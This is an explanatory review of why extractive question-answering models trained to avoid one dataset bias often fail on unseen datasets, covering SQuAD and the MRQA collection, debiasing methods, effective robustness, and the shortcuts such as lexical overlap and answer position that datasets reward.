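# Why question-answering models trained to avoid one bias often fail on unseen datasets

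## Question-answering datasets, their biases and the tests used

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a given passage. Researchers train these models on large datasets of passages, questions and marked answers. The datasets contain patterns that predict the answer but aren't part of the task. For example, the answer is often near words that the passage shares with the question. A model can learn to use such a pattern instead of reading the passage, and this is very hard to detect from its score on other questions from the same dataset.

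Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave the neural network BiDAF a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks and asked which of them was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF correctly picked John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence to the end of the paragraph saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and BiDAF picked Jeff Dean instead.

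The obvious fix is to train the model on paragraphs with misleading sentences until they no longer mislead it. Suppose this works and the model answers "John Elway" again. When given a trivia question and a page of web snippets from a dataset it wasn't trained on, it may still do no better than before the extra training, or do worse. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) repeatedly found this pattern with debiasing, which means changing the training data or training objective with the aim of reducing a model's use of a bias. A model can improve on the first test without improving on the second because the two tests measure different things.

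### How a model marks an answer

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with a Wikipedia paragraph that defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". One question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". Another asks where droplets collide with ice crystals, and the answer is "within a cloud". Every answer is a stretch of the passage, so a model only has to choose where it starts and ends, without composing any text.

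*BERT* (2018), which introduced the pre-trained language model of that name, gives a simple recipe for this. The question and the passage enter the model as a single sequence. The model turns each word i of the passage into a list of numbers, a vector Tᵢ, which depends on the surrounding words and on the question. Fine-tuning, the further training on question-answering data, adds only two new vectors, S for the start and E for the end. The probability that the answer starts at word i is

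P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the words of the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability for the end. A span from word i to word j has the score S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, and the model outputs the span with the highest score among those whose end does not come before their start. For "within a cloud", the start score should peak at "within" and the end score at "cloud". For "gravity", both should peak at the same word.

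The training objective is only to raise the log-probability of the answer's correct start and end. The word "gravity" may score highly because the model has learned that "under" introduces a cause here, or because the word is close to "precipitation" and "falls". The objective rewards both equally, so the model can learn shortcuts like the second.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also defined the two scores in common use. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Take a reference answer "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model that marks "monsoon trough". Without the article the reference has four words and the model's answer two, both of which occur in the reference. Precision, the share of the model's words that are right, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of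 the reference's words that the model found, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

EM for this answer is 0. If a second annotator had marked "the monsoon trough", both scores would be 1, because the score for each question is its best match among the reference answers. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the monsoon pair from the answers of human annotators, whose disagreements were mostly over inessential words like these, so an EM of 0 does not always mean that the passage was misread.

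### The datasets

Twelve datasets recur in research on this problem. Whether question writers could see the passage matters a good deal, because writers tend to borrow wording from a passage they can see. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues note this about SQuAD in *Natural Questions*.

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions | Source of the passages | Passage in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes |
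| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | CNN articles | No, only headline and summary points |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | Web search results | No |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Google snippets | No |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | Yes |
| Natural Questions | Users of Google search | Wikipedia | No |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes |
| RACE | Exam writers | English exams in China | Yes |
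| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Abstracts of research articles | No |
| DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Film plots from IMDb | No, only Wikipedia's plot of the same film |
| RelationExtraction | Templates filled with known facts | Wikipedia sentences | No |
| TextbookQA | Domain experts | School science textbooks | Yes |

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph, with instructions to use their own words and an interface that blocked copying and pasting. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) went further and split the work between two groups. One group wrote questions from an article's headline and summary points, and the other marked answers in the full text. *DuoRC* (Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2018) used two accounts of the same film to similar effect. For example, a question about who gives the hero a "handgun" has its answer in a plot summary that mentions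 only a "revolver".

TriviaQA and SearchQA pair existing questions with text found afterwards. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, searched the web for each question, and kept the pages that contained the answer string. For *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) did much the same with an archive of *Jeopardy!* clues and about fifty Google snippets per clue. This method takes little work but is noisy, because a page can contain the answer without supporting it. For example, a page can mention *The Guns of Navarone* without connecting the film to the wartime campaign in the question. Joshi and colleagues checked their pages and found that they contained the information needed to answer somewhat more than three quarters of the questions.

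It is not always clear what counts as writing a question independently of the passage. Joshi and colleagues list NewsQA among the datasets whose questions depend on the evidence, with a footnote about the summaries, but the later MRQA collection lists it as independent.

Natural Questions consists of search queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google, such as "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". Annotators marked the answer, here "jet-black", on a Wikipedia page. The Google users wanted to know the answer, whereas SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions with the answer already in front of them.

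Two of the datasets are meant to test harder kinds of reading. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has questions designed to require two paragraphs. In one, the reader must name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple"; one paragraph identifies the singer, Andrew Wood, and the other names the band, Malfunkshun. Yang and colleagues also limited the development and test sets to questions that their own model could not answer confidently and correctly. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) has questions written to require counting, sorting and arithmetic over a paragraph, such as which kicker kicked the most field goals.

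The questions in RACE come from exams for Chinese students aged about 12 to 18. *RACE* (2017) presents the dataset as the first large one built from tests of human reading, and *EMBRACE* (2023) adds that human experts wrote every question and all four of its answer options. Instead of writing each question individually, RelationExtraction's makers turned a database relation such as "educated at" into the template "Where was x educated at?" and filled in the names.

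### The MRQA format and its three splits

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted eighteen datasets, including all twelve in the table, to one extractive format for a public competition on generalisation. Every answer must appear as a span in the passage. The format joins passages made up of several documents or paragraphs into one text and cuts everything after the first 800 tokens (words or punctuation marks).

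The conversion changes some datasets considerably. DROP keeps the questions with an answer in the text and loses those whose answer is a computed number. RACE keeps only its high-school part, without the answer options or questions like "which of the following" that need them. HotpotQA loses the eight irrelevant paragraphs that originally accompany the two useful ones, and the passages in Natural Questions shrink from a whole Wikipedia page to the part that holds the answer. A score on the MRQA version of a dataset is therefore not comparable with a score on the original. Fisch and colleagues also warn that a multiple-choice question without its options may have several correct answers in the passage, and they checked random examples by hand to limit this problem.

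The collection has three splits:

- Split I holds the first six datasets in the table, SQuAD to Natural Questions. Competitors could train on them, and they did not count towards the final score.
- Split II holds the other six, DROP to TextbookQA. Competitors received some examples to check their systems against during development, but could not train on them.
- Split III holds six datasets whose identity the organisers kept secret until the end: BioProcess, ComplexWebQuestions, MCTest, QAMR, QAST and TREC.

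The organisers ranked systems by F1 averaged over the twelve datasets of Splits II and III, with each dataset counting equally. Later research has often used the same splits outside the competition, training on one or more datasets from Split I and testing on Split II.

### Bias and shortcut

A bias is a property of a dataset, while a shortcut is a behaviour of a model. Models learn features that connect inputs to answers in their training data. Mikula and colleagues count such a feature as a bias if some valid example of the task contradicts it, however well it fits the training data. For example, "the answer stands near words from the question" fits many SQuAD questions, but it gives the wrong answer for the paragraph with Jeff Dean, which is still a valid example and whose correct answer is John Elway.

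A dataset may contain a bias that a particular model does not exploit. A model may also apply a shortcut learned from its training data to another dataset, which lowers its score if that dataset lacks the matching bias and raises it if the bias is present.

### Three tests that measure different things

An in-domain test uses new examples from the dataset the model was trained on. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly split SQuAD's 536 articles, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so the test paragraphs are new to the model. But the training and test questions came from the same crowdworkers, instructions and interface, so they share any habits in how the questions were written, and a shortcut that works in training will also work on the test set.

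A counterexample set consists of questions that a model gets wrong if it follows one particular bias. To build theirs, Jia and Liang altered each question ("Super Bowl" becomes "Champ Bowl"), made up a fake answer, and combined the two into a statement to add to the end of the paragraph. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and discarded statements that contradicted the true answer, because a model could otherwise be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Since the set tests for one weakness, a model may pass because it reads better or because it has learned to avoid that bias, and the score alone doesn't show which.

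An out-of-domain test evaluates a model on a dataset for the same task that it was not trained on. "Domain" here means a dataset rather than a subject, so SQuAD and HotpotQA count as two domains even though both draw on Wikipedia. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MULTIQA*, compare datasets by the language of the passage, the language of the question and the kind of reasoning involved. They also distinguish this test from transfer, in which a model is first trained on some examples from the new dataset.

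A model may score low on an out-of-domain dataset because it relies on shortcuts, but also because the passages are five times as long, the questions come from a quiz show, or the annotators marked longer answer spans. A high score is ambiguous too, because two datasets can share a bias, particularly if their makers collected them in similar ways. Mikula and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a shared bias can score higher on the new dataset and still be easier to fool.

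### Three ways to reduce a bias in training

In one bias-reduced setting, researchers add counterexamples to the training data. They can insert misleading sentences like the one about Jeff Dean into training paragraphs, or use examples already in the dataset. For instance, Mikula and colleagues split the training examples into two groups by a bias and repeat examples from the smaller group until the groups are the same size. The model still learns from each example in the same way.

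Changing the training objective alters how much the model learns from each example without changing the data. This usually requires a second model, called a bias model, which is deliberately limited to using only the bias in question. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020), for example, measures how many questions a model can answer without seeing them. If the bias model solves an example, the main model can learn little about reading from it, so the new objective reduces that example's influence. *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (2026) uses a typical weighting for this reduction. The weight is the probability the bias model gave to the correct start or end position if its prediction was right, and zero otherwise, which leaves the example with its full influence.

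Unlike both of these approaches, adversarial data collection doesn't require anyone to identify the bias beforehand. People write questions while a model answers them live, and they earn a reward for the questions it gets wrong. Dua and colleagues used a strict version for DROP, letting workers submit only questions that BiDAF answered incorrectly. This removes questions that BiDAF can solve with shortcuts, whatever those shortcuts are, but also questions it answers correctly without them. The remaining questions therefore differ from ordinary ones in more than their biases.

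The same material can be used for training in one experiment and for testing in another. For example, researchers can add misleading sentences to test paragraphs to make a counterexample set, or to training paragraphs to create a bias-reduced setting. DROP, which was collected adversarially, is also an out-of-domain test for a model trained on SQuAD.

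## How far scores fall when the dataset changes

Even without debiasing, a model usually loses much of its score on an unseen dataset. A debiasing method can recover only the part of this loss caused by the bias it removes.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In 2019, Talmor and Berant measured the loss across ten datasets. They fine-tuned BERT on 75,000 examples from one large dataset at a time and tested it on the others without further training. They fixed the number of examples so that the biggest datasets would not have an advantage. For comparison, they also trained BERT on each target dataset. The table gives some of their results, in EM. The version of TriviaQA shown uses Google snippets as passages.

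| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

Each column shows how the choice of training data affects the score on one test. BERT scores 78.0 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD, 60.4 after training on NewsQA, and only 23.3 after training on SearchQA. NewsQA is the best substitute for SQuAD's own training data, and using it lowers the score by 17.6 points, or 23%. Averaged over the datasets, the best substitute lowered the score by 31.5%. This figure is optimistic because someone who needs a model for a new kind of text doesn't know beforehand which dataset will be the best substitute. Sen and Saffari (2020) later made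 a similar table with a different selection of datasets.

Scores in different columns are harder to compare. BERT trained on HotpotQA scores only 24.2 on a version of that dataset where a search system supplied ten paragraphs per question. A SQuAD-trained model scores 11.8 on the same version, which is about half of 24.2 but looks far worse beside the 78.0 on SQuAD.

Talmor and Berant repeated the experiment with DocQA, an older network without BERT's pretraining. BERT's scores on unseen datasets were 21.2% higher on average, but the gain varied with the type of text. When the models were trained on NewsQA and tested on SQuAD, using BERT raised EM from 41.9 to 60.4. When they were trained on TriviaQA's web snippets and tested on SearchQA's, it raised EM only from 38.5 to 39.2. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, which may explain why it helped little with web snippets.

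### Three causes of the loss

Talmor and Berant trace the loss to the three features by which they compare datasets: passage language, question language and reasoning.

The same TriviaQA questions were paired with three sets of passages: Wikipedia pages, Google snippets and Bing snippets. BERT scored 60.7 on the Google version after training on it, but 48.4 after training on the Wikipedia version. Since only the passages differed, the 12.3-point drop comes from them. When BERT was trained on Bing snippets instead, its score on the Google version dropped by only 3.5 points.

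Results on WikiHop show the effect of the question's language. WikiHop and HotpotQA both require combining several Wikipedia paragraphs, but WikiHop's questions are pairs of an entity and a relation from a database rather than sentences. BERT scored 52.9 on WikiHop when trained on WikiHop, but only 10.2 when trained on HotpotQA.

SQuAD and DROP both consist of crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, which makes them a natural pair for comparing reasoning. BERT trained on SQuAD scored only 5.5 on DROP's numerical questions. Training on HotpotQA gave the best score of any substitute for DROP's own training data, 9.1. Even BERT trained on DROP reached only 17.9, partly because some answers had to be calculated and could not be marked in the passage.

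Removing a bias from SQuAD leaves all of these differences in place. Suppose that training on misleading sentences stops BERT from answering "Jeff Dean". Its training data still consists only of Wikipedia paragraphs, which average 137 tokens, and questions by SQuAD's crowdworkers. The data includes no *Jeopardy!* clues, no sets of search snippets like SearchQA's, which average 749 tokens in the MRQA version, and no questions that require comparing numbers. If these gaps account for most of the drop in score, removing the bias will hardly change the score.

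Further training on a modest amount of data from the new dataset can raise scores sharply. Talmor and Berant took the SearchQA-trained BERT that had scored 23.3 on SQuAD and trained it further on 15,000 SQuAD examples, after which it scored 70.2. BERT trained on those 15,000 examples alone scored 70.1, so the earlier training on SearchQA had made almost no difference. On WikiHop, the same kind of further training raised scores from at most 12.6 to about 50. Talmor and Berant conclude that the model was capable of the task and that the unfamiliar form of the questions had held it back. However, the added examples also expose the model to the new dataset's biases, so some of the gain may come from new shortcuts, and EM on the same dataset cannot separate these from better reading.

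### When only the source of the text changes

Datasets usually differ in many ways at once, and even human scores differ by about 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) therefore built four new test sets that differ from SQuAD mainly in the source of their passages: new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched SQuAD's passage lengths and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay. They ran more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard on these test sets, called SquadShifts.

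On average, the models lost 3.8 F1 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Miller and colleagues also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 SQuAD examples. Their own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new questions were not much harder for a careful reader.

A fall in score could also have arisen because researchers had spent four years choosing models by their SQuAD scores. To separate the possible reasons, Miller and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and its error on a new test set S′ into three gaps:

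L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

D is all the questions that SQuAD's procedure could have produced, and D′ is all those that the same procedure could produce from the new source. Scores on S and D differ when repeated use of a test set inflates its scores. Scores on D and D′ differ because of the new kind of text. Scores on D′ and S′ differ by chance, depending on which questions ended up in the sample, and this difference is small, about 0.6 points either way for the new Wikipedia set.

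The new Wikipedia set has the same kind of text as the old test set, so lower scores on it would mainly reflect overuse of the old set. Scores on the two sets differed by only 1.5 points on average, and the newest models showed no sign of a larger drop. Nearly all of the loss on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come from the change in text. Shortcuts that fail on the new text may still cause part of that loss.

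Models with higher SQuAD scores also did better on the new sets. Across the models, each additional point on SQuAD came with 1.02 points on the *New York Times*, 1.19 on Reddit and 1.36 on Amazon. The better models therefore lost somewhat less on Reddit and Amazon, but the best remained well below the human scores.

### Training on many datasets

If unfamiliar passages and questions cause much of the loss, more varied training data should reduce it. Talmor and Berant tested this by training a model on 15,000 examples from each of five datasets, which kept the total at 75,000, and evaluating it on five smaller datasets outside the mixture. On average, it scored only 3.7% below a model trained on the best single source for each test dataset. The best source was HotpotQA for DROP and TriviaQA for several others, so training on the mixture avoids having to guess which source to use.

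Enlarging the mixture from about 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised scores on the smaller datasets by 26% on average. Much of this average comes from DROP, which rose from 6.3 to 11.3, while the other four gained between 8% and 17%. WikiHop, whose form of question appears in none of the five datasets in the mixture, improved little and finished at 13.3, far below the 52.9 that BERT reaches with WikiHop's own data.

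Talmor and Berant also trained the larger version of BERT on the 375,000 examples and called the result MULTIQA. On the SQuAD paragraphs to which Jia and Liang had added misleading sentences, MULTIQA scored 73.1 F1, compared with 66.3 for the same version of BERT trained without the other datasets. The varied training data raised the score on this counterexample test by almost 7 points, even though no one had targeted the bias.

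The MRQA competition tested multi-dataset training on a larger scale. Fisch and colleagues provided a baseline, BERT-Large trained on up to 75,000 examples from each of the six Split I datasets, which averaged 61.8 F1 on the twelve unseen datasets. Baidu's D-Net won against nine other entries with an average of 72.5, 10.7 points above the baseline. The table shows the baseline and five of the entries.

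| Entry | Pretrained model | F1 on the six training datasets | F1 on the twelve unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| HLTC | XLNet | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| CLER | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 66.1 |
| Adv. Train | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 62.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |

Stronger pretrained models raised scores more than special training techniques did. The top three entries all used XLNet, a newer model than BERT, and Fisch and colleagues credit this change alone with a significant gain both in-domain and out-of-domain. Among the special techniques, the Adv. Train team trained a second network to predict, from the main model's internal vectors, which dataset an example came from. They then trained the main model to make these predictions fail, so that it would keep only features that all the datasets share.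 This added 1.9 points to the smaller version of BERT but only 0.4 to BERT-Large, and it lowered scores on some datasets. The Delphi team tried translating training text into another language and back to add variety, but dropped the idea because it brought no improvement. Using fewer examples from SearchQA and TriviaQA did help them.

Fisch and colleagues also tested whether the baseline just needed examples from the target datasets. They fine-tuned it separately on the development examples of each Split II dataset, which numbered between 674 and 2,948 per dataset. The baseline gained 4.6 points on average but caught up with D-Net on only one dataset, RelationExtraction, whose question templates cover a limited number of relations. On the other five, D-Net still scored higher without any training on the target dataset. Talmor and Berant reported much larger recoveries, but used up to 15,000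 examples.

### Effective robustness

The six systems in the MRQA table have the same order in both columns of scores. An out-of-domain gain may therefore mean only that a model has become better in general, without becoming any less sensitive to a change of dataset. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, separated the two with a measure from an image-classification study by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on other datasets and fitted a trend to the models with ordinary full fine-tuning. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above this trend:

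effective robustness = out-of-domain F1 − the out-of-domain F1 that the trend predicts from in-domain F1

Take some invented numbers. Fully fine-tuned models with 80 F1 on SQuAD average 55 on the other datasets, and those with 90 average 65. A model with 80 on SQuAD and 60 elsewhere has an effective robustness of 60 − 55 = 5. A model with 90 and 65 has an effective robustness of 0, even though it is better on both tests. Now suppose that a debiasing method raises a model from 80 and 55 to 84 and 59. Its score on unseen datasets has gone up by 4 points, but so would that of any fully fine-tuned model that improved by 4 points on SQuAD. Its effective robustness is still 0. (The real trend is close to a straight line only after converting each score p, written as a fraction, to ln(p / (1 − p)), but the idea is the same.)

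Awadalla and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets: SQuAD, the four SquadShifts sets and eleven from the MRQA collection. Almost all the models scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among fully fine-tuned models, the SQuAD score largely predicted the average score on the other datasets. Architecture type did not affect effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on the other datasets than its SQuAD score predicts. Among BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Training only a small fraction of a model's parameters did not improve it either, although researchers had hoped this would preserve more of the model's general ability.

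The experiment included two methods for making models more robust, RXF and FreeLB. During training, both slightly alter the vectors that represent the input words, so that the model learns to give stable answers. Neither method raised models noticeably above the trend. This is only indirect evidence about debiasing, because the methods don't target a particular bias and training against several biases at once has brought some gains on unseen datasets. But it does show that stability against small artificial changes does not necessarily help on a new dataset. Taori and colleagues similarly found, in a study of 204 image classifiers, that robustness to artificial changes such as added noise often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

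Models used without fine-tuning were more robust to a change of dataset. In zero-shot use, a model receives only the passage and the question. In in-context learning, its input also includes a few solved examples, and its parameters stay the same. Both methods gave clearly positive effective robustness, though not necessarily higher scores on unseen datasets. The best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model scored about the same on those datasets, although the fine-tuned one was more than 10 points ahead on SQuAD.

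The same change appears gradually as training data increases. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, more examples improved the SQuAD score but lowered effective robustness. Models that learned to write out the answer kept more of their robustness than models with added vectors for marking the answer's start and end. On SearchQA, however, zero-shot and in-context use had an advantage only in two large models, GPT-J and OPT-175B. SQuAD was the only training dataset in the experiment, so the trend could differ for models trained on another dataset, such as TriviaQA.

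Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, extended the fine-tuning evidence to 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters. No reading-comprehension model with an in-domain F1 above 90 kept a similar score out-of-domain. Among models with at least 85 F1 in-domain, the best result on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences was 84.1, which was 9.7 points below that model's in-domain score. The best result on NewsQA was 66.6, a drop of 24.9 points. By 2023, strong fine-tuned models lost far more points on an ordinary new dataset than on the misleading sentences. But in classification tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, Gupta and colleagues found 14 pairs of training and test datasets on which a model with over 90% accuracy lost at most 3 points.

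### Large language models fine-tuned on one dataset

Large language models can now answer questions about a passage without fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, compared several of them with smaller models fine-tuned on SQuAD2, a version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions. On SQuAD2, the fine-tuned RoBERTa, with 124 million parameters, scored 82.4 F1, and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, scored 73.7. On five other question-answering datasets, Llama beat all the fine-tuned models on three. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size, because Llama is more than 500 times larger than RoBERTa. It also somewhat understates the language models' performance, because EM and F1 penalise wordy answers even when they are correct.

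Testing whether fine-tuning itself narrows a large model requires comparing the same model before and after. Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, using Mistral-7B and a version of Natural Questions with 3,800 examples, some of them unanswerable. Fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy on the dataset's own test from 64.7% to 60.0%. Its average on four general benchmarks of knowledge and common sense fell from 64.6% to 58.8%. The largest fall was on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, from 59.6% to 45.7%.

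They attribute this to the wording of the reference answers. A question can have many correct answers, and a model may assign a very low probability to the annotators' version even when it would have given an equivalent answer. Training on the annotators' version then changes the model substantially without teaching it anything about the question. They therefore replaced the reference answer with the model's own answer wherever that was correct, in 66% of the examples. For most of the others, they used the model's paraphrase of the reference. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 67.1%, and the general benchmarks fell only to 62.1%. Part of the loss of general ability therefore came from how the answers were phrased rather than from biases that connect questions to passages. However, the four benchmarks don't test reading, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on unseen extractive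 datasets.

Fine-tuning can also raise scores on the dataset it targets while barely changing them on others. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on multi-step questions in the style of CUAD, a dataset of legal contracts. The model gained 16% to 18% on CUAD-style test questions. On two other multi-step datasets, the best F1 after training was 23.6 on HotpotQA, up from 23.0, and 13.7 on MuSiQue, up from 13.1. The paper attributes most of the CUAD-style gain to learning the expected answer style and citation format. The model answered the HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions without passages, so those scores measure how far multi-step reasoning carried over, but not reading.

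Recent base models can also score low on the MRQA collection. *PT-MoE* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-1B, trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, averaged 60.9 F1 on the six in-domain datasets and 51.4 on the six out-of-domain ones. The organisers' 2019 BERT-Large baseline scored 76.3 and about 57 on the same splits. However, LoRA trained only 106,000 parameters in the Llama experiment, so the result is only weak evidence of how well full fine-tuning would do.

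More controlled tests have also found an advantage for in-context use. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested pretrained models on information they could not have learned in pretraining, supplying it either in the input or through fine-tuning. In-context learning often generalised more flexibly, although fine-tuning did well in some cases. Fine-tuned models did better when their training data also included conclusions the model had drawn in context.

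### Whether reinforcement learning differs

The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, for instance their F1 score against the reference. This depends less on imitating the annotators' wording, so it might cause less narrowing.

Much of the literature supports the view that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) surveys comparisons in several tasks and reports that it usually does, including by 8 points on unfamiliar medical multiple-choice questions. But the result depends on the supervised data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning with appropriate data can match or exceed reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tests. *Rethinking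 "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found the same with a carefully mixed dataset when both methods were allowed the same number of generated answers. If the supervised model is trained on one narrow source, its lower score may therefore be due to the data rather than the method.

In question answering, the evidence comes mainly from multi-step questions. *R1-Searcher* (2025) used HotpotQA and the similar dataset 2WikiMultihopQA to train models to look up information while answering. Reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on both datasets and on the unseen dataset Bamboogle, apparently because the models searched at better moments and with more relevant queries. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models were trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue. Of those three datasets, the models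 still improved most on the one they were trained on.

A higher F1 after reinforcement learning also does not necessarily mean that a model relies more on the passage. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on HotpotQA with F1 as the reward, which raised its F1 on that dataset from 44.2 to 56.3. Before and after training, they also gave the model passages that contradicted facts the original model could recall without a passage. Of the answers that matched either the passage or the remembered fact, 55.8% matched the passage before training and 56.9% after. Over four training runs, the average change was 0.6 percentage points.

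Gupta and Gupta showed a model pairs of answers, one from a passage and one from memory, and trained it directly to prefer the passage's. When the two conflicted in the way they had in training, the model then followed the passage 96.4% of the time, up from 58.6%. Its HotpotQA F1 stayed at 44.4. The same training lowered HotpotQA F1 from 56.6 to 53.6 in a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and by 9.5 points in a Llama model of similar size.

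## The shortcuts that datasets reward

Question-answering models do worse on unseen datasets partly because they rely on shortcuts. Most of the biases behind these shortcuts come from how people wrote the questions or how researchers chose the passages.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, measured how often a question's answer appears in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question, ignoring common words such as "the". It did for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, 46.3% of NewsQA questions and 20.5% of TriviaQA questions. SQuAD's passages have only about five sentences, so chance accounts for some of its matches. But NewsQA and TriviaQA passages both average about thirty sentences, so chance should affect them about equally. Much of the difference between those two probably comes from the summaries that NewsQA's question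 writers had read.

Crowdworkers also seem to favour the start of a paragraph. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers, or 32%, are in the first sentence. If answers were spread evenly over five sentences, the figure would be 20%. Crowdworkers also tend to ask about whatever stands out, such as a paragraph's only date or the person it is mostly about, so a model can sometimes guess the answer without knowing the question.

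### The main biases

The question word often indicates the type of answer. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF just the word "When", and it still selected November 2014. Given only the first two words of each SQuAD question, BiDAF reached an F1 of at least 0.5 on 22.4% of questions. On WikiHop, where the first word names a database relation such as "country_of_citizenship", that word alone gave an average F1 of 47.5, compared with 49.3 for the full question.

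A model can find the right sentence by looking for words that the question and passage share, known as lexical overlap. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example question "Why do these defections occur?" with a passage that includes "Most of these defections occur because of economic or financial factors". A model can match "defections occur" and select the words after "because of" as the answer. If the passage instead has "Most of these errors are caused by economic or financial factors", the model has to recognise a paraphrase.

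When a sentence contains several candidate answers, their distance from words in the question helps a model choose among them. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives the example "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates in brackets, so a model only needs to pick the dates closest to the church's name. Mikula and colleagues found that only 1,651 of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set have an answer more than seven words from the nearest question word.

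Some answers are easy to find without reading the question. In a shortened passage that Lai and colleagues use, the only name is "Palácio da Alvorada", the residence of Brazil's president, so a model that always marks the most prominent name would answer correctly.

Most answers in SQuAD are short, which biases models trained on it toward short answers, and they make more errors when the correct answer is long. This bias can raise or lower a model's score depending on how much text the annotators marked as the answer. One NewsQA question asks for the name of a flight, and the passage mentions "United Airlines Flight 93". The annotators marked only "93", so a model that gives the short answer gets full marks. If they had marked the whole name, which is equally correct, the same model would score 0 on exact match (EM).

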